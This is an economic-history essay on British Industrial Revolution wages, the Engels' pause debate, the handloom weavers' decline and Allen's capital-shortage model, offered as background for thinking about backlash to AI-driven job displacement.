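# British industrial-revolution wages and unrest as evidence about political backlash to AI displacement

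## What changed in British work between 1760 and 1850?

Between roughly 1760 and 1850, the period usually called the Industrial Revolution, Britain moved from making goods by hand in cottages and small workshops to making many of them by machine in factories. For much of that time, output per worker rose while average pay barely moved. Some trades collapsed, and workers broke machines, rioted and campaigned for the vote. Writers on AI now treat the period as evidence about how a population might react if AI takes over much of its work.

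Until the 1830s, cotton was the only industry that used factory machines widely enough to displace large numbers of artisans, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). Cotton grew from about 1% of British national income in the early 1780s to 7 or 8% by 1811–13, and made up 42% of British exports by 1814–16.

### Cloth before the factory

In 1760 making cloth took several steps, and families did most of them at home. Someone carded the raw fibre (combed it straight) and drew it into a loose rope called roving. A spinner stretched and twisted the roving into yarn on a wheel with a single spindle. A weaver then fixed strong threads lengthwise on a loom (the warp) and passed softer ones across them (the weft). Under this arrangement, which historians call the domestic system, merchants often supplied the materials, sometimes rented out the equipment, and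 paid by the piece.

Spinning was probably the largest employment outside farming. The economic historian Ben Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that around 1770 about 700,000 people, or 8% of the British population, spun wool, flax or cotton. Nearly all of them were women, with some children. The women spun in the months when there was no farm work for them.

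The whole household took part in weaving. In a passage quoted by Acemoglu and Johnson, the historian E. P. Thompson describes small children winding bobbins, older ones checking the cloth for faults, and the wife taking a turn at the loom between chores. The family ate together and set its own hours. By one account, weavers worked four days a week in the good years between 1780 and 1800.

### The spinning machines

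James Hargreaves's spinning jenny came first. Styles's *What was Cotton for* dates it to 1764–6. A hand spinner pulls out a length of roving, twists it, stops, and winds the new yarn onto the spindle. The jenny let one person do this on a whole row of spindles at once. The spinner powered it by hand, and small jennies fitted in a cottage. In 1784 Richard Arkwright, a rival inventor, estimated that two-thirds of all jennies were in workers' homes.

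Arkwright's water frame dates from 1769. World History Encyclopedia's *The Textile Industry in the British Industrial Revolution* explains that rollers did the job of fingers and thumbs, and that the machine drew out, twisted and wound the yarn in one continuous motion. The yarn was strong enough for warp. An early version ran on a single horse and later ones on water wheels, so the frame went into mills. Historians have found that there were 210 such mills in Lancashire and Yorkshire by the mid-1790s, with roughly another 100 in the English midlands and 50 in Scotland.

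Samuel Crompton's mule of 1779 combined the two designs and could spin almost any yarn, warp or weft, coarse or fine. *After the great inventions* (Maw, Solar and colleagues, 2022) collects contemporary estimates of 4,000 mule spindles in 1784, 700,000 in 1789 and 4.2 million in 1811, by then 90% of the total. Crompton made the 1811 count himself while asking Parliament for money, so he may have undercounted rival machines. The paper's own evidence, from 1,465 newspaper advertisements for spinning machinery, suggests that the mule had overtaken the jenny by the early 1790s. By the mid-1790s owners were fitting power to their mules and housing them in large factories.

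Spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took more than 50,000 hours in the early 1700s, according to Acemoglu and Johnson. The mule cut that to 2,000 hours in 1780, a 100-spindle version to 1,000 around 1790, and power-assisted mules to about 300 around 1795. For one person working twelve hours a day, 250 days a year, that is a fall from nearly seventeen years of work to 25 days.

But the starting figure is too high for ordinary cloth. Maw and colleagues point out that the historian H. Catling's influential estimate of the same 50,000 hours is for a very fine yarn that nobody in Britain spun before the mule existed, so Catling had to take the hand-spinning rate from Indian workers. The gains were smaller and came later for the coarser yarn that Lancashire women made. The table gives the length of yarn per worker per day on each machine, as a multiple of a hand spinner's daily output in the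 1760s.

| Machine | 1770s | 1790s | Early 1830s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jenny | 3 | 9 | almost out of use |
| Water frame (later the throstle, its successor) | 6 | 12 | 95 |
| Mule | 5 | 18 | 104 |

Most of the improvement came after the famous inventions, as mechanics made the machines bigger and faster and owners needed fewer people to run them. The multiples also leave out quality, since the frame and the mule made finer yarn than the wheel. Even on these lower numbers, a man in the 1830s with two mules and a few children to help him spun nearly as much in one long day as a woman at a wheel had spun in a year. A ninefold gain was probably enough to put hand spinners out of work.

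Economists call it displacement when people lose work or pay because a machine takes over their tasks. How badly displacement hurt the spinners is disputed. Acemoglu and Johnson follow the older historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, who thought that cotton spinners soon found other work because cheap yarn created a boom in weaving. They also see no mass unemployment in the economy as a whole. Schneider disagrees. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied to a royal commission's survey for its 1834 report on poor relief, 14% reported no work at all for women and 34% reported little or irregular work. In a smaller group of places that also appear in a survey from around 1770, more than 40% had once had spinning, but none mentioned it by the 1830s.

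Both accounts may be right about different people, since a cotton spinner in Lancashire lived amid the weaving boom, unlike a wool spinner in a Suffolk village. The parish replies do not show the size of the loss, because they record whether a place had work for women, not how many women lacked it.

### The power loom and the thresher

Weaving remained a hand trade for a generation longer. In 1784 some gentlemen from Manchester told Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who had never seen anyone weave, that a weaving machine was impossible. He replied that somebody in London had just exhibited an automaton that played chess. The automaton actually had a man hidden inside. Cartwright patented his first loom the next year, but by his own account it took two strong men to work it, and they could do so only slowly and for a short time.

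The lasting obstacle to power weaving was that, as Baines (1835) tells it in *The History of the Cotton Manufacture*, a worker had to keep stopping the loom to brush paste onto the warp as it unrolled. Each loom therefore still needed one man, and the owner saved nothing. William Radcliffe, a Stockport manufacturer, and his employee Thomas Johnson solved this with a machine, patented in 1803 and 1804, that pasted and dried the warp beforehand. Adoption was still slow. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820, 55,500 in 1829 and perhaps 100,000 in 1833. By 1823 a fifteen-year-old minding two steam looms could weave seven pieces of shirting a week, while a very good hand weaver could weave two.

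Handloom weavers, who worked hand-operated looms, usually at home and for piece rates, remained numerous over the same years. Acemoglu and Johnson give 108,000 of them in cotton in 1788 and 240,000 in 1820, and witnesses before Parliament in 1833 put the number between 200,000 and 250,000. Their pay collapsed during this period, so displacement lowered earnings in this trade long before it reduced employment.

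The most important new machine on farms was the thresher. Threshing loosens the grain from the husk, and labourers did it by hand with a flail, a hinged stick swung overhead, through the winter, when farms had the least other work to offer. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) reports that threshing supplied up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, but the early models were expensive and broke down, and farmers adopted them in large numbers only after about 1810. A horse-driven machine raised output per worker about fivefold and a water-driven one about tenfold. A passage by Caprettini and Voth, reprinted in Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019), says the machine could do in weeks what had kept labourers busy for months.

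### The factory

Machines that ran on water or steam had to be near their power source, and workers had to go to them. The first large spinning mills employed several hundred people each, and some soon had 1,000 to 1,500. The owner now decided who used the machines, for how long and under what rules. Much of the new workforce consisted of women and children, who cost less and whom managers found easier to control. In Thompson's account, a weaver who took mill work lost standing, going from "a self-motivated man, however poor" to somebody's servant. This helps explain why so many weavers stayed at home on bad pay, although factory jobs for them were also scarce, with about 11,000 in cotton in 1820.

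Factories replaced only a small share of the lost spinning work. Schneider finds that less than 1% of the British population in 1851 worked in factory jobs directly created by the new spinning technology, and that men and boys held more than half of those jobs.

Two measures help in judging whether workers as a whole gained. The real wage is pay adjusted for the cost of living, so it measures what a worker can buy; if wages and prices both double, the real wage stays where it was. The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital and land. Simple arithmetic connects the two. Average pay divided by output per worker gives the labour share, so if output per worker goes up by half and pay stands still, the share falls by a third. (This is only approximate with real wages, because the prices of what workers buy and of what the country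 produces can drift apart.)

### Votes, unions and poor relief

Workers had few lawful ways to object to these changes. Before 1832, fewer than one British man in ten could vote, and in practice no women could. Landowners dominated Parliament. Manchester, the centre of the cotton trade, had no MP of its own, according to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*

Unions were little help. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made it a crime for workers to band together for higher pay or shorter hours. The law also forbade employers to combine, but Acemoglu and Johnson say the government never enforced that part. Contemporaries reported that mill owners in the same area agreed not to hire workers who had left one another's mills.

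That left poor relief, which each parish in England and Wales provided for its own poor by taxing local property. In the parishes for which Caprettini and Voth have figures, spending in 1803 averaged about 14 shillings per inhabitant but ranged from roughly fourpence to five pounds. When a local trade failed, the district that had just lost the income had to pay for the relief.

Backlash means organised opposition to a technology or its owners, whether through votes, strikes, lobbying, protest or violence. In 1800 most British workers could not vote and risked prison for striking. They could petition, and did so many times, and some also rioted.

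### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1764–66 | Hargreaves builds the spinning jenny |
| 1769 | Arkwright patents the water frame |
| 1779 | Crompton completes the mule; rioters attack spinning machines in Lancashire |
| 1785 | Cartwright patents his first power loom |
| 1786 | Meikle invents the threshing machine |
| Mid-1790s | Power-assisted mules enter large factories |
| 1799–1800 | Parliament passes the Combination Acts |
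| 1803–04 | Radcliffe and Johnson's patents make the power loom practical |
| 1811–16 | The Luddites, organised textile workers, break machines |
| 1819 | Cavalry charge a reform meeting in Manchester, the "Peterloo Massacre" |
| 1830–32 | Farm workers destroy threshing machines in the Swing riots |
| 1832 | The Reform Act widens the vote and gives Manchester seats in Parliament |
| 1833 | The Factory Act limits child labour; Britain has about 100,000 power looms |
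| 1834 | Parliament overhauls poor relief |
| 1846 | Parliament repeals the Corn Laws, which had kept grain dear |
| 1850 | Official returns count 20.9 million cotton spindles in factories |

Writers on AI keep returning to these decades partly because they have no other example as large. Schneider and Hillary Vipond argued in 2023 that the first Industrial Revolution may be the only precedent for the automation now under way. Writers also cite the period because, as Johnson told Knowable Magazine, "miracle machines" arrived and most people did not benefit, at least not for a long time. Their usual example is the handloom weaver, although Schneider considers the hand spinners an earlier and more significant case in *Stranded spinsters*.

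## How far did wages fall behind output, and for whom?

The economic historian Robert Allen coined the term "Engels' pause" for the decades, roughly 1790 to 1840, when British output per worker rose and the average real wage hardly did. The name refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of industrial workers in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845). Most writers who mention the wage lag use Allen's figures. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) estimated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

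His breakdown by period puts the worst of the lag after 1800. The last two columns below compound his yearly rates over each period.

| Period | Output per worker, % a year | Real wage, % a year | Output per worker, whole period | Real wage, whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 11% | 17% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 21% | 0% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.86 | 40% | 29% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 | 51% | 89% |

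Before 1800 wages grew slightly faster than output, though neither grew much. Over the next thirty years output per worker rose by about a fifth, but the average wage did not rise. Wages began to rise after 1830 but still trailed output, mostly in the early years.

On these figures, the owners of capital received the gains in output that did not go to wages. Allen estimates that the labour share fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth, then recovered by 1900. Capital's share rose from 20% to over 40%, while landowners' share shrank. The profit rate (yearly profits divided by the value of the capital stock, before allowing for wear) rose from nearly 10% to 15% in the early nineteenth century and passed 20% around 1850.

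However, nobody at the time recorded the nation's profits. Allen estimates them by subtracting wages and land rents from his estimate of national income, so if his wage series is too low, his profits are too high. He also interpolates his output figures up to 1860 from estimates for just five years (1760, 1780, 1801, 1831 and 1860), so they are too coarse to date precisely when wages began to lag behind output.

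The headline comparison of 12% wage growth with 46% growth in output per worker also needs correcting. Nicholas Crafts, who had helped produce the output estimates that Allen used, points out in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2020) that the 12% comes from an earlier index by the historian Charles Feinstein. Allen's own wage index rises by 18% between 1780 and 1840, and his method gives 39% for output per worker, not 46%. On the corrected figures, wages still grew only about half as fast as output per worker, rather than a quarter as fast.

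### What goes into a real wage

To build a real-wage series, a historian collects pay records from as many trades as possible and averages them, weighting each trade by the number of people who worked in it. The historian then draws up a typical family's budget, including bread and rent, and tracks its cost from year to year. Dividing pay by that cost gives the real wage. If average pay rises from 10 shillings a week to 12 while the cost of the same budget rises from 10 shillings to 11, the real wage has risen by about 9%.

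Most of the disagreement about real wages comes from prices. Feinstein and Gregory Clark, the leading optimist about wages in this period, have very similar figures for money wages. But between 1815 and 1851, real wages rise by 21% in Feinstein's series, 25% in Allen's and 51% in Clark's. Acemoglu and Johnson trace much of the gap to bread. In 2005 Clark gave bread 18.5% of the family budget, while Feinstein had given bread and flour about 30%. Clark's low figure was based partly on a political pamphlet from 1734, which Allen rejected as evidence of what families spent. Clark later raised his figure.

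Clark and Allen still disagree about what bread cost. Clark estimates its price from the price of wheat because he thinks the quality of the loaf changed. Allen uses the retail price of a legally defined standard loaf. Acemoglu and Johnson side with Allen because Clark has no direct evidence that bread got worse, and they note that switching grain series greatly changes the whole index. Allen did adopt Clark's data on rents, however, because he thought them better than Feinstein's.

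Wage estimates depend on which occupations they include, because trades fared so differently. A series built from farm or building wages leaves out the handloom weavers, whose pay collapsed.

Working time is harder to adjust for. Many surviving records give daily wages, which researchers have usually converted to yearly incomes by assuming 250 days of work a year. If people worked more days per year over time, their yearly incomes rose faster than these estimates imply. Some of the growth in output per worker would then also have come from longer work rather than better machines, as Allen concedes about his own figures.

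Families lived on more than one wage. When a spinning mill took away the earnings of a labourer's wife, the household became poorer, but a series of men's wages would not show the loss. No price index captures living conditions in the new towns. Acemoglu and Johnson cite a part of Manchester where 7,095 people shared 33 privies.

### The case against the pause

Clark disputes Allen's figures for both wages and output. He estimates that real wages rose by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, and that output per person grew by only 29% between 1760 and 1860, compared with Crafts's older estimate of 73%. If he is right, workers gained more from the Industrial Revolution than anyone else.

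Allen replies that even Clark's wage series contains a pause, though a milder one, but he spends more effort on the output figures. Clark finds slow growth because he puts national income in 1801 well above the accepted £232 million, arguing that tax evasion had hidden the difference. His evidence is the rent that charities charged on new lettings. But rents were rising fast during the wars with France, so new lettings cost more than the average property. Contemporaries who estimated national income around 1801 also came close to the accepted figure, with estimates between £204 million and £243 million. And Clark's numbers imply no productivity growth outside textiles, although studies of iron, canals, shipping and farming have all found some. Clark's argument about output seems to me weaker than his argument about wages.

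In *Unreal wages?* (2018), Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf instead used 6,800 payments to men who worked on yearly contracts in England between 1260 and 1850. Many of these men also got board and lodging, which the records seldom value, so Humphries and Weisdorf added the cost of a standard basket of food, clothing, fuel and rent. They assumed that a day labourer worked as many days as it took to earn the same income, since otherwise men would have switched from one kind of contract to the other. On that assumption, the working year grew from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 in the Industrial Revolution. By Crafts's count, real incomes in their series rose by 35% between 1780 and 1840, nearly as much as output.

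This argument works well for yearly income but less well for daily pay. A man who works 300 days instead of 250 at the same daily wage earns 20% more, but his employer pays no more for each day. The method also assumes that workers moved freely between jobs, so that farm servants can represent all workers. That assumption doesn't fit the handloom weavers, whose pay fell by more than half while farm wages held roughly steady. Even Humphries and Weisdorf find that the labour share dropped below 60% in early industrialisation before recovering to 65%.

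Crafts keeps Allen's wage data but compares them with newer yearly estimates of national output, and he adjusts wages for prices in two ways. Dividing pay by the cost of living shows what a worker could buy. Dividing it by the average price of everything Britain produced gives the "product wage", which shows what labour cost employers relative to what they sold and determines the labour share. The two measures diverged because British goods such as cotton cloth were getting cheaper, while workers spent most of their money on food. All three columns start from 100 in 1770, and the figures are rounded.

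| Year | Output per worker | Real wage (cost of living) | Product wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 104 | 105 | 97 |
| 1790 | 104 | 109 | 98 |
| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 104 |
| 1810 | 119 | 110 | 110 |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 | 112 |
| 1830 | 125 | 114 | 124 |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 | 140 |
| 1850 | 154 | 149 | 165 |
| 1860 | 164 | 155 | 167 |

By this estimate, labour's share was 55.8% in 1800 and 60.2% in 1860. Profits rose from 17.2% of national income in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, but mostly at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 21.8% to 8.5%. Crafts describes this shift as a transfer from the old rich to the new rich.

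The choice of prices cannot explain the whole disagreement, since Allen also found a fall in the labour share, from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841, when he used money values throughout. But other evidence favours Crafts. A separate estimate for 1856 puts the labour share at 57.8%, far above the 44.4% in Allen's 2009 data for 1860. Allen's own later work, which uses contemporary tables of incomes by social class, gives 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846. The fall in the labour share is the least certain part of Engels' pause. The slow growth in what wages could buy is much better established, and Crafts's figures confirm it.

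The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, publicised Crafts's findings in a short commentary, ITIF (2020), and made a broader objection in December 2025. Its *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* describes the fifty-year wait for higher wages as "at best contested and, at worst, simply wrong". It points to the stable labour share, slow productivity growth, debt from the Napoleonic Wars and a run of bad harvests.

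It is fair to call the claim that real wages stagnated "contested", but not "simply wrong". War debt and bad harvests might explain the stagnation, but they are not evidence that real wages rose. Slow productivity growth left less to share out, which is a good reason not to blame everything on greedy mill owners, but it did not make workers better off. In Crafts's table, real wages rose about 12% in the fifty years to 1820. ITIF also cites an article that found large gains after 1820. This appears to be by Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson, who argued in 1983 that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Feinstein sharply reduced their estimate in 1998 using better data on prices and budgets.

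### How long did the lag last?

The answer depends on the data series and the start and end years. In the table below, the 1780–1840 figures come from Crafts and the 1770–1833 figures from Acemoglu and Johnson. The exception is output per worker, where both figures come from Crafts and the second period ends in 1830. Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda based their 2023 estimate on farm wages and adjusted for changes in each county's population.

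| Rise in the real wage | 1780–1840 | 1770–1833 |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly and co-authors, with Allen's prices | – | 8% |
| Kelly and co-authors, with Clark's prices | – | 13% |
| Feinstein | 12% | 21% |
| Allen | 18% | – |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% | – |
| Clark | 46.5% | 40% |
| *Output per worker, for comparison* | *38%* | *25% (to 1830)* |

Feinstein's estimate rises from 12% to 21% when the period moves back about a decade. Money wages changed slowly in these years while food prices fluctuated sharply, so ending in a year when food was cheap can make a whole half-century look better. Feinstein's wage series lags far behind output between 1780 and 1840, but hardly at all between 1770 and the early 1830s. Clark's series shows no lag in either period.

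The estimates agree more closely on when real wages started to rise. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, Clark's figures show little or no increase until well into the 1810s, while Feinstein's and Allen's show little or none until the mid to late 1820s. Nearly everyone accepts that real wages grew steadily from the mid or late 1830s.

Wages can also stagnate without falling behind output. In Crafts's table, the real wage barely moved between 1790 and 1820, but output per worker did not grow much either. The gap between them was widest around 1840 and had narrowed a good deal by 1850. Between 1790 and 1830, most of a working life, the average real wage rose by less than 5% while output per worker rose by about 20%. This lag appears even in the figures of Crafts, who thinks others have exaggerated the pause in wage growth.

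### The handloom weavers

Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, thinks the average wage stood still while some workers gained and others lost. In Lancashire, real wages rose consistently for building workers and, after a dip during the wars with France, for men in the cotton mills. Farm wages held steady. Pay fell in the hand trades, and handloom weavers alone made up 10% of the male workforce in 1820.

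In 1806 a handloom weaver in cotton earned about 240 old pence a week, or exactly one pound. By 1820 the figure was 99 pence. Cotton factory workers earned 121 pence in 1806 and 124 in 1820. These averages come from the statistician George Henry Wood, who compiled them in 1910, and Acemoglu and Johnson combine them with his employment figures to get average pay in the whole industry:

- 1806: (184,000 weavers × 240 + 90,000 factory workers × 121) ÷ 274,000 = about 200 pence
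- 1820: (240,000 weavers × 99 + 126,000 factory workers × 124) ÷ 366,000 = about 108 pence

Average pay nearly halved in Britain's most innovative industry. Weavers were about two-thirds of the workforce in both years and factory pay rose slightly, so the fall came almost entirely from lower pay for weavers rather than from people moving into worse-paid jobs. Adjusted for the cost of living, weavers' pay fell by more than half, whether one uses Allen's prices or Clark's.

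The start date matters here too, because 1806 was near the peak of the boom set off by cheap machine-spun yarn. Crafts, who also draws on Wood, gives weavers' weekly pay as 75 pence in 1770, 276 pence in 1805 and 75 pence again in 1830. Weavers' money wages were therefore back where they had been before the boom, but other people's had risen in the meantime. In the 1770s weavers earned about as much as farm labourers. By the 1830s farm labourers' daily pay had risen by at least 60%, which left weavers well behind them.

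Near Colne, in Lancashire, a weaving family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814, 23 in 1820 and 12 in 1833. Loom repairs, rent and similar costs took about 5 shillings a week in 1814 and still took more than 4 in 1833, so the amount left for food, clothes and everything else fell from nearly 47 shillings to less than 8.

Such figures may be unreliable. Weavers were paid by the piece, so their income depended on how much cloth they made, and many worked longer as rates fell. By the 1830s, observers thought they were working 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. Much of the evidence also reached Parliament while weavers were petitioning it for help, which gave them a motive to exaggerate. One parliamentary calculation found that a weaver's weekly income bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, but it took a simple average of flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat,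 so the potatoes dominate the result. Still, the Hammonds found the same decline in reports from people who had no sympathy for the weavers. And because many weavers worked longer hours, their hourly pay, if anything, fell further than their weekly pay.

### Why the weavers stayed

While their pay was collapsing, the number of weavers went up. Wood's figures have no large fall until the 1830s.

| Year | Handloom weavers in cotton | Cotton factory workers |
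|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 107,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 187,000 |
| 1835 | 188,000 | 220,000 |
| 1839 | 135,000 | 259,000 |
| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 |

Until 1815 handloom weavers had no reason to leave the trade, because they still earned more than factory workers. Newcomers kept arriving, since the work was easy to learn and needed little equipment. By 1820 a weaver earned about a fifth less than a factory worker, yet the number of weavers declined slowly. The historian David Landes attributed this to the obstinacy of men who would not give up their independence. That was probably part of the reason, but factories also had only 11,000 weaving jobs for 240,000 weavers. Going back to farm work was probably difficult too, partly because enclosure had reduced the common land.

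Some weavers did move, but into other hand trades. Allen describes them taking up framework knitting, making stockings on a hand-powered machine that was not difficult to learn. The extra workers pushed down pay there too, and by the 1840s poverty was endemic among the knitters. Mechanization could therefore lower earnings in a trade it had not yet reached. According to Allen, this is why the average working-class wage did not rise until factories had replaced the hand trades.

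The cotton spinners of the previous generation had been able to take up weaving while its pay was still rising, although Schneider's parish evidence suggests that spinners in places without a weaving boom may have lost their earnings altogether. The weavers had no similar boom to turn to, because cheaper cloth did not create enough work elsewhere to absorb them. Acemoglu and Johnson suspect that the contrast between the two groups helped change the economist David Ricardo's mind about machinery.

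Losses of that kind are easy to miss in wage statistics, because a real-wage series averages the pay of people who have work. It includes a weaver who stayed at his loom for a lower wage, but not a woman who lost her spinning work and found nothing else. There were about three times as many hand spinners around 1770 as cotton handloom weavers at their peak, so the larger displacement may have had less effect on the average wage.

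## Why did wages lag, and why did the lag end?

Economists have blamed the lag on expensive food, a shortage of capital, and machines that replaced workers who had little bargaining power. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they imply different dates for the lag, and the actual dates are fairly well known. Real wages hardly moved between 1790 and the 1820s, began to rise steadily in the 1830s, and had closed most of the gap with output by 1850.

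### War, harvests and the Corn Laws

Britain was at war with France almost continuously from 1793 to 1815. It already imported some of its wheat, and the war made wheat very expensive to ship. O'Rourke (2005), in *The worldwide economic impact of the Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars*, cites a contemporary estimate that carrying a quarter of wheat (eight bushels) from the Baltic cost 30 to 50 shillings in 1810, compared with four and a half shillings in 1837. He calculates that the price of wheat relative to textiles was 57% higher during the war than in the thirteen years before it, and 47% higher than in the fifteen years after it. Shortages could have been worse, but when British harvests failed in 1809 and 1810, Napoleon let France sell food to Britain because he thought draining the country of gold would hurt it more than withholding food.

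Machines were making cloth cheaper in these years, so the price of wheat would have risen relative to cloth even in peacetime. But after 1815 wheat fell relative to cloth even though cloth kept getting cheaper, so the war must have had a large effect of its own.

Wages continued to stagnate after the war ended in 1815, which counts against the war as an explanation. In the figures Crafts uses, real wages rose by only about 4% between 1810 and 1830, although Britain and France were at peace for most of that time.

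The Corn Laws might explain the rest of the lag. After the Napoleonic Wars, Parliament tightened the duties on imported grain, and it did not abolish them until 1846. In *The Economic Consequences of Sir Robert Peel*, Irwin and Chepeliev (2020) put the average duty before repeal at 28%. They simulated its removal in a model of the British economy in 1841 that tracks what each industry bought from the others. In the simulation, grain became only 4 to 5% cheaper, and real wages rose by about 1%.

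The effect is small for three reasons. Britain bought so much wheat that its extra demand raised the foreign price by 6 to 9%. Imports made up only 10 to 15% of the grain that Britons consumed, and foreign grain was not a perfect substitute for British grain. Other models give larger gains, with a low of 3 to 6% for all workers and a high of 12% for unskilled workers. The 12% comes from a model in which British demand does not affect world prices, which is implausible because Britain dominated world trade in manufactures.

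The dates also fit poorly with the idea that repealing the Corn Laws ended the lag. Real wages rose by about 11% between 1830 and 1840, before repeal, and their growth just after repeal in 1846 was close to the existing trend. The duty on imported grain passed 40% in the mid-1830s, when wages were starting to rise. After 1828 the duty varied with the British price, so it was high when grain was cheap. Cheap American grain arrived in quantity only after 1870, a generation too late to have ended the lag.

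Food prices also help explain the lag. On Crafts's figures, output per worker grew by 0.31% a year from 1800 to 1830, while the real wage, which measures pay against the prices of what workers bought, grew by 0.15%. The product wage, which measures pay against the prices of what employers sold, grew by 0.59%, so labour was becoming more expensive for employers faster than output per worker was rising. Workers spent mostly on food and gained little from cheaper cloth, much of which went abroad. The price of British exports relative to imports fell by about 44% between 1801 and 1840, so foreign customers received a good part of the gain from British machines.

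Population growth also pushed up food prices. Between 1770 and 1820 the population grew by 1.13% a year, three times as fast as in the previous seventy years. *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) reports estimates that the economy before the Industrial Revolution could support population growth of just under 0.5% a year without wages falling. By 1820 there were about 35% more people than that rate would have produced, and in earlier times the excess would have cut real wages by about a quarter. Instead, real wages had risen by nearly 12% since 1770. Crafts suggests that slow wage growth may have been a good outcome in the circumstances.

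### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, tried to work out what machines did to wages while the weavers' pay was still collapsing. He began as an optimist. The first edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817) did not mention that machinery might harm workers. The same year, the writer John Barton sent him an argument that it could, and Ricardo rejected it. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour.

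Ricardo even argued the point with a fellow economist, J. R. McCulloch. *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (2019) recounts that he objected by letter to an article McCulloch published in 1820. McCulloch's next article, apparently a response, set out what economists later called the compensation theory, that people who lose work to machines find it elsewhere because the machines create new demand. Within months Ricardo had changed sides. In a new chapter, "On Machinery", in the third edition of the *Principles* (1821), he wrote that replacing labour with machinery "is often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers".

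He explained that he had wrongly assumed that whatever raised a country's net income (profits and rents) must also raise its gross income, which includes the goods that support workers. In his example, a capitalist starts each year with £13,000 of food and other necessaries, which go to his workers as wages. They produce £15,000 worth, and he consumes the extra £2,000. One year he has half of them build a machine. At the end of that year he has a machine worth £7,500 but only £7,500 of necessaries, and after he consumes his usual £2,000, he has £5,500 left for wages. His profit is unchanged and he is no poorer, but he can now employ fewer than half of his workers.

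Acemoglu and Johnson think that events changed Ricardo's mind. He entered Parliament in 1819 and joined its committee on the Poor Laws, just as the weavers' complaints peaked. In his first speech he called the inadequacy of wages one of two great evils that needed a remedy. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that nobody has found the moment when he changed his mind. Ricardo's chapter also resembles the argument Barton had sent him, so he may simply have taken four years to accept it.

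Other economists treated the problem as an exception. Nassau Senior's *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830) allowed only two cases in which machinery could lower wages in general. In the first, which was Ricardo's, building the machine takes labour away from producing what workers consume. In the second, the machine itself uses up more of those goods than it produces. On one reading, Ricardo was not very pessimistic either, since he expected higher productivity to increase saving and eventually the demand for labour.

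### Allen's shortage of capital

Allen turned a similar idea into a model of the whole economy. Better technology made capital scarce, so its owners earned more. They invested part of the extra profit, and wages caught up once there was enough capital to go with the technology.

Y is national output, L the number of workers, K the capital stock and T the land. A measures how effective technology makes each worker, so AL is the amount of "effective labour". Written partly in words, and with the values Allen uses for most of the period, his main equations are:

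- Output: Y = f(AL, K, T)
- Capital: K this year = K last year + investment − 0.024 × K last year
- Investment = (0.196 × capital's share of income + 0.138 × land's share) × Y
- Wage = labour's share × Y/L
- Profit rate = capital's share × Y/K
- Rent = land's share × Y/T

The 0.024 is the share of the capital stock that wears out each year. In the investment equation, capitalists save 19.6% of their income, landowners save 13.8%, and workers save nothing, which is roughly what surviving household budgets show for workers. A shift of income towards profits therefore raises investment, so growth and inequality depend on each other in the model. Allen called an earlier version a "Cambridge-Cambridge" model in *Capital Accumulation, Technological Change, and the Distribution of Income* (2005), because the production side came from economists in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the savings side from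 Cambridge, England.

For f he chose a flexible formula, known as the translog, that allows the shares of income to change. With his estimates filled in, it implies:

Labour's share = 5.97 + 1.73 ln K − 1.39 ln(AL) − 0.34 ln T

More capital raises labour's share of income, but if effective labour grows by 1% while capital and land stay constant, that share falls by about 1.4 percentage points.

The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, which measures how easily employers can replace one with the other. Allen puts it at about 0.2 in 1810. At that value, if labour becomes 10% more expensive relative to capital, employers use only about 2% more capital per worker. He says the figure is so low because much investment went into housing and infrastructure, which every extra urban worker needed, and because most industries had no choice of method. In the 1760s,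 for example, weavers in high-wage England and low-wage India used similar looms.

### A worked example

A simpler economy without land shows how this can hold down wages. Let

Y = 1/(0.5/(AL) + 0.5/K)

The elasticity of substitution here is 0.5. Each worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which in this case is 0.5Y²/(AL²).

At first A, L and K are all 1, so output is 1 and the wage is 0.5. If technology makes each worker 50% more effective, A rises to 1.5 and output rises to 1/(0.333 + 0.5) = 1.2. The wage falls slightly, to 0.5 × 1.44/1.5 = 0.48, although output per worker has risen by a fifth. If capital then grows to 1.5, output rises to 1.5 and the wage to 0.75.

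| | Output | Wage | Profit per unit of capital | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, K = 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| A = 1.5, K = 1 | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 40% |
| A = 1.5, K = 1.5 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% |

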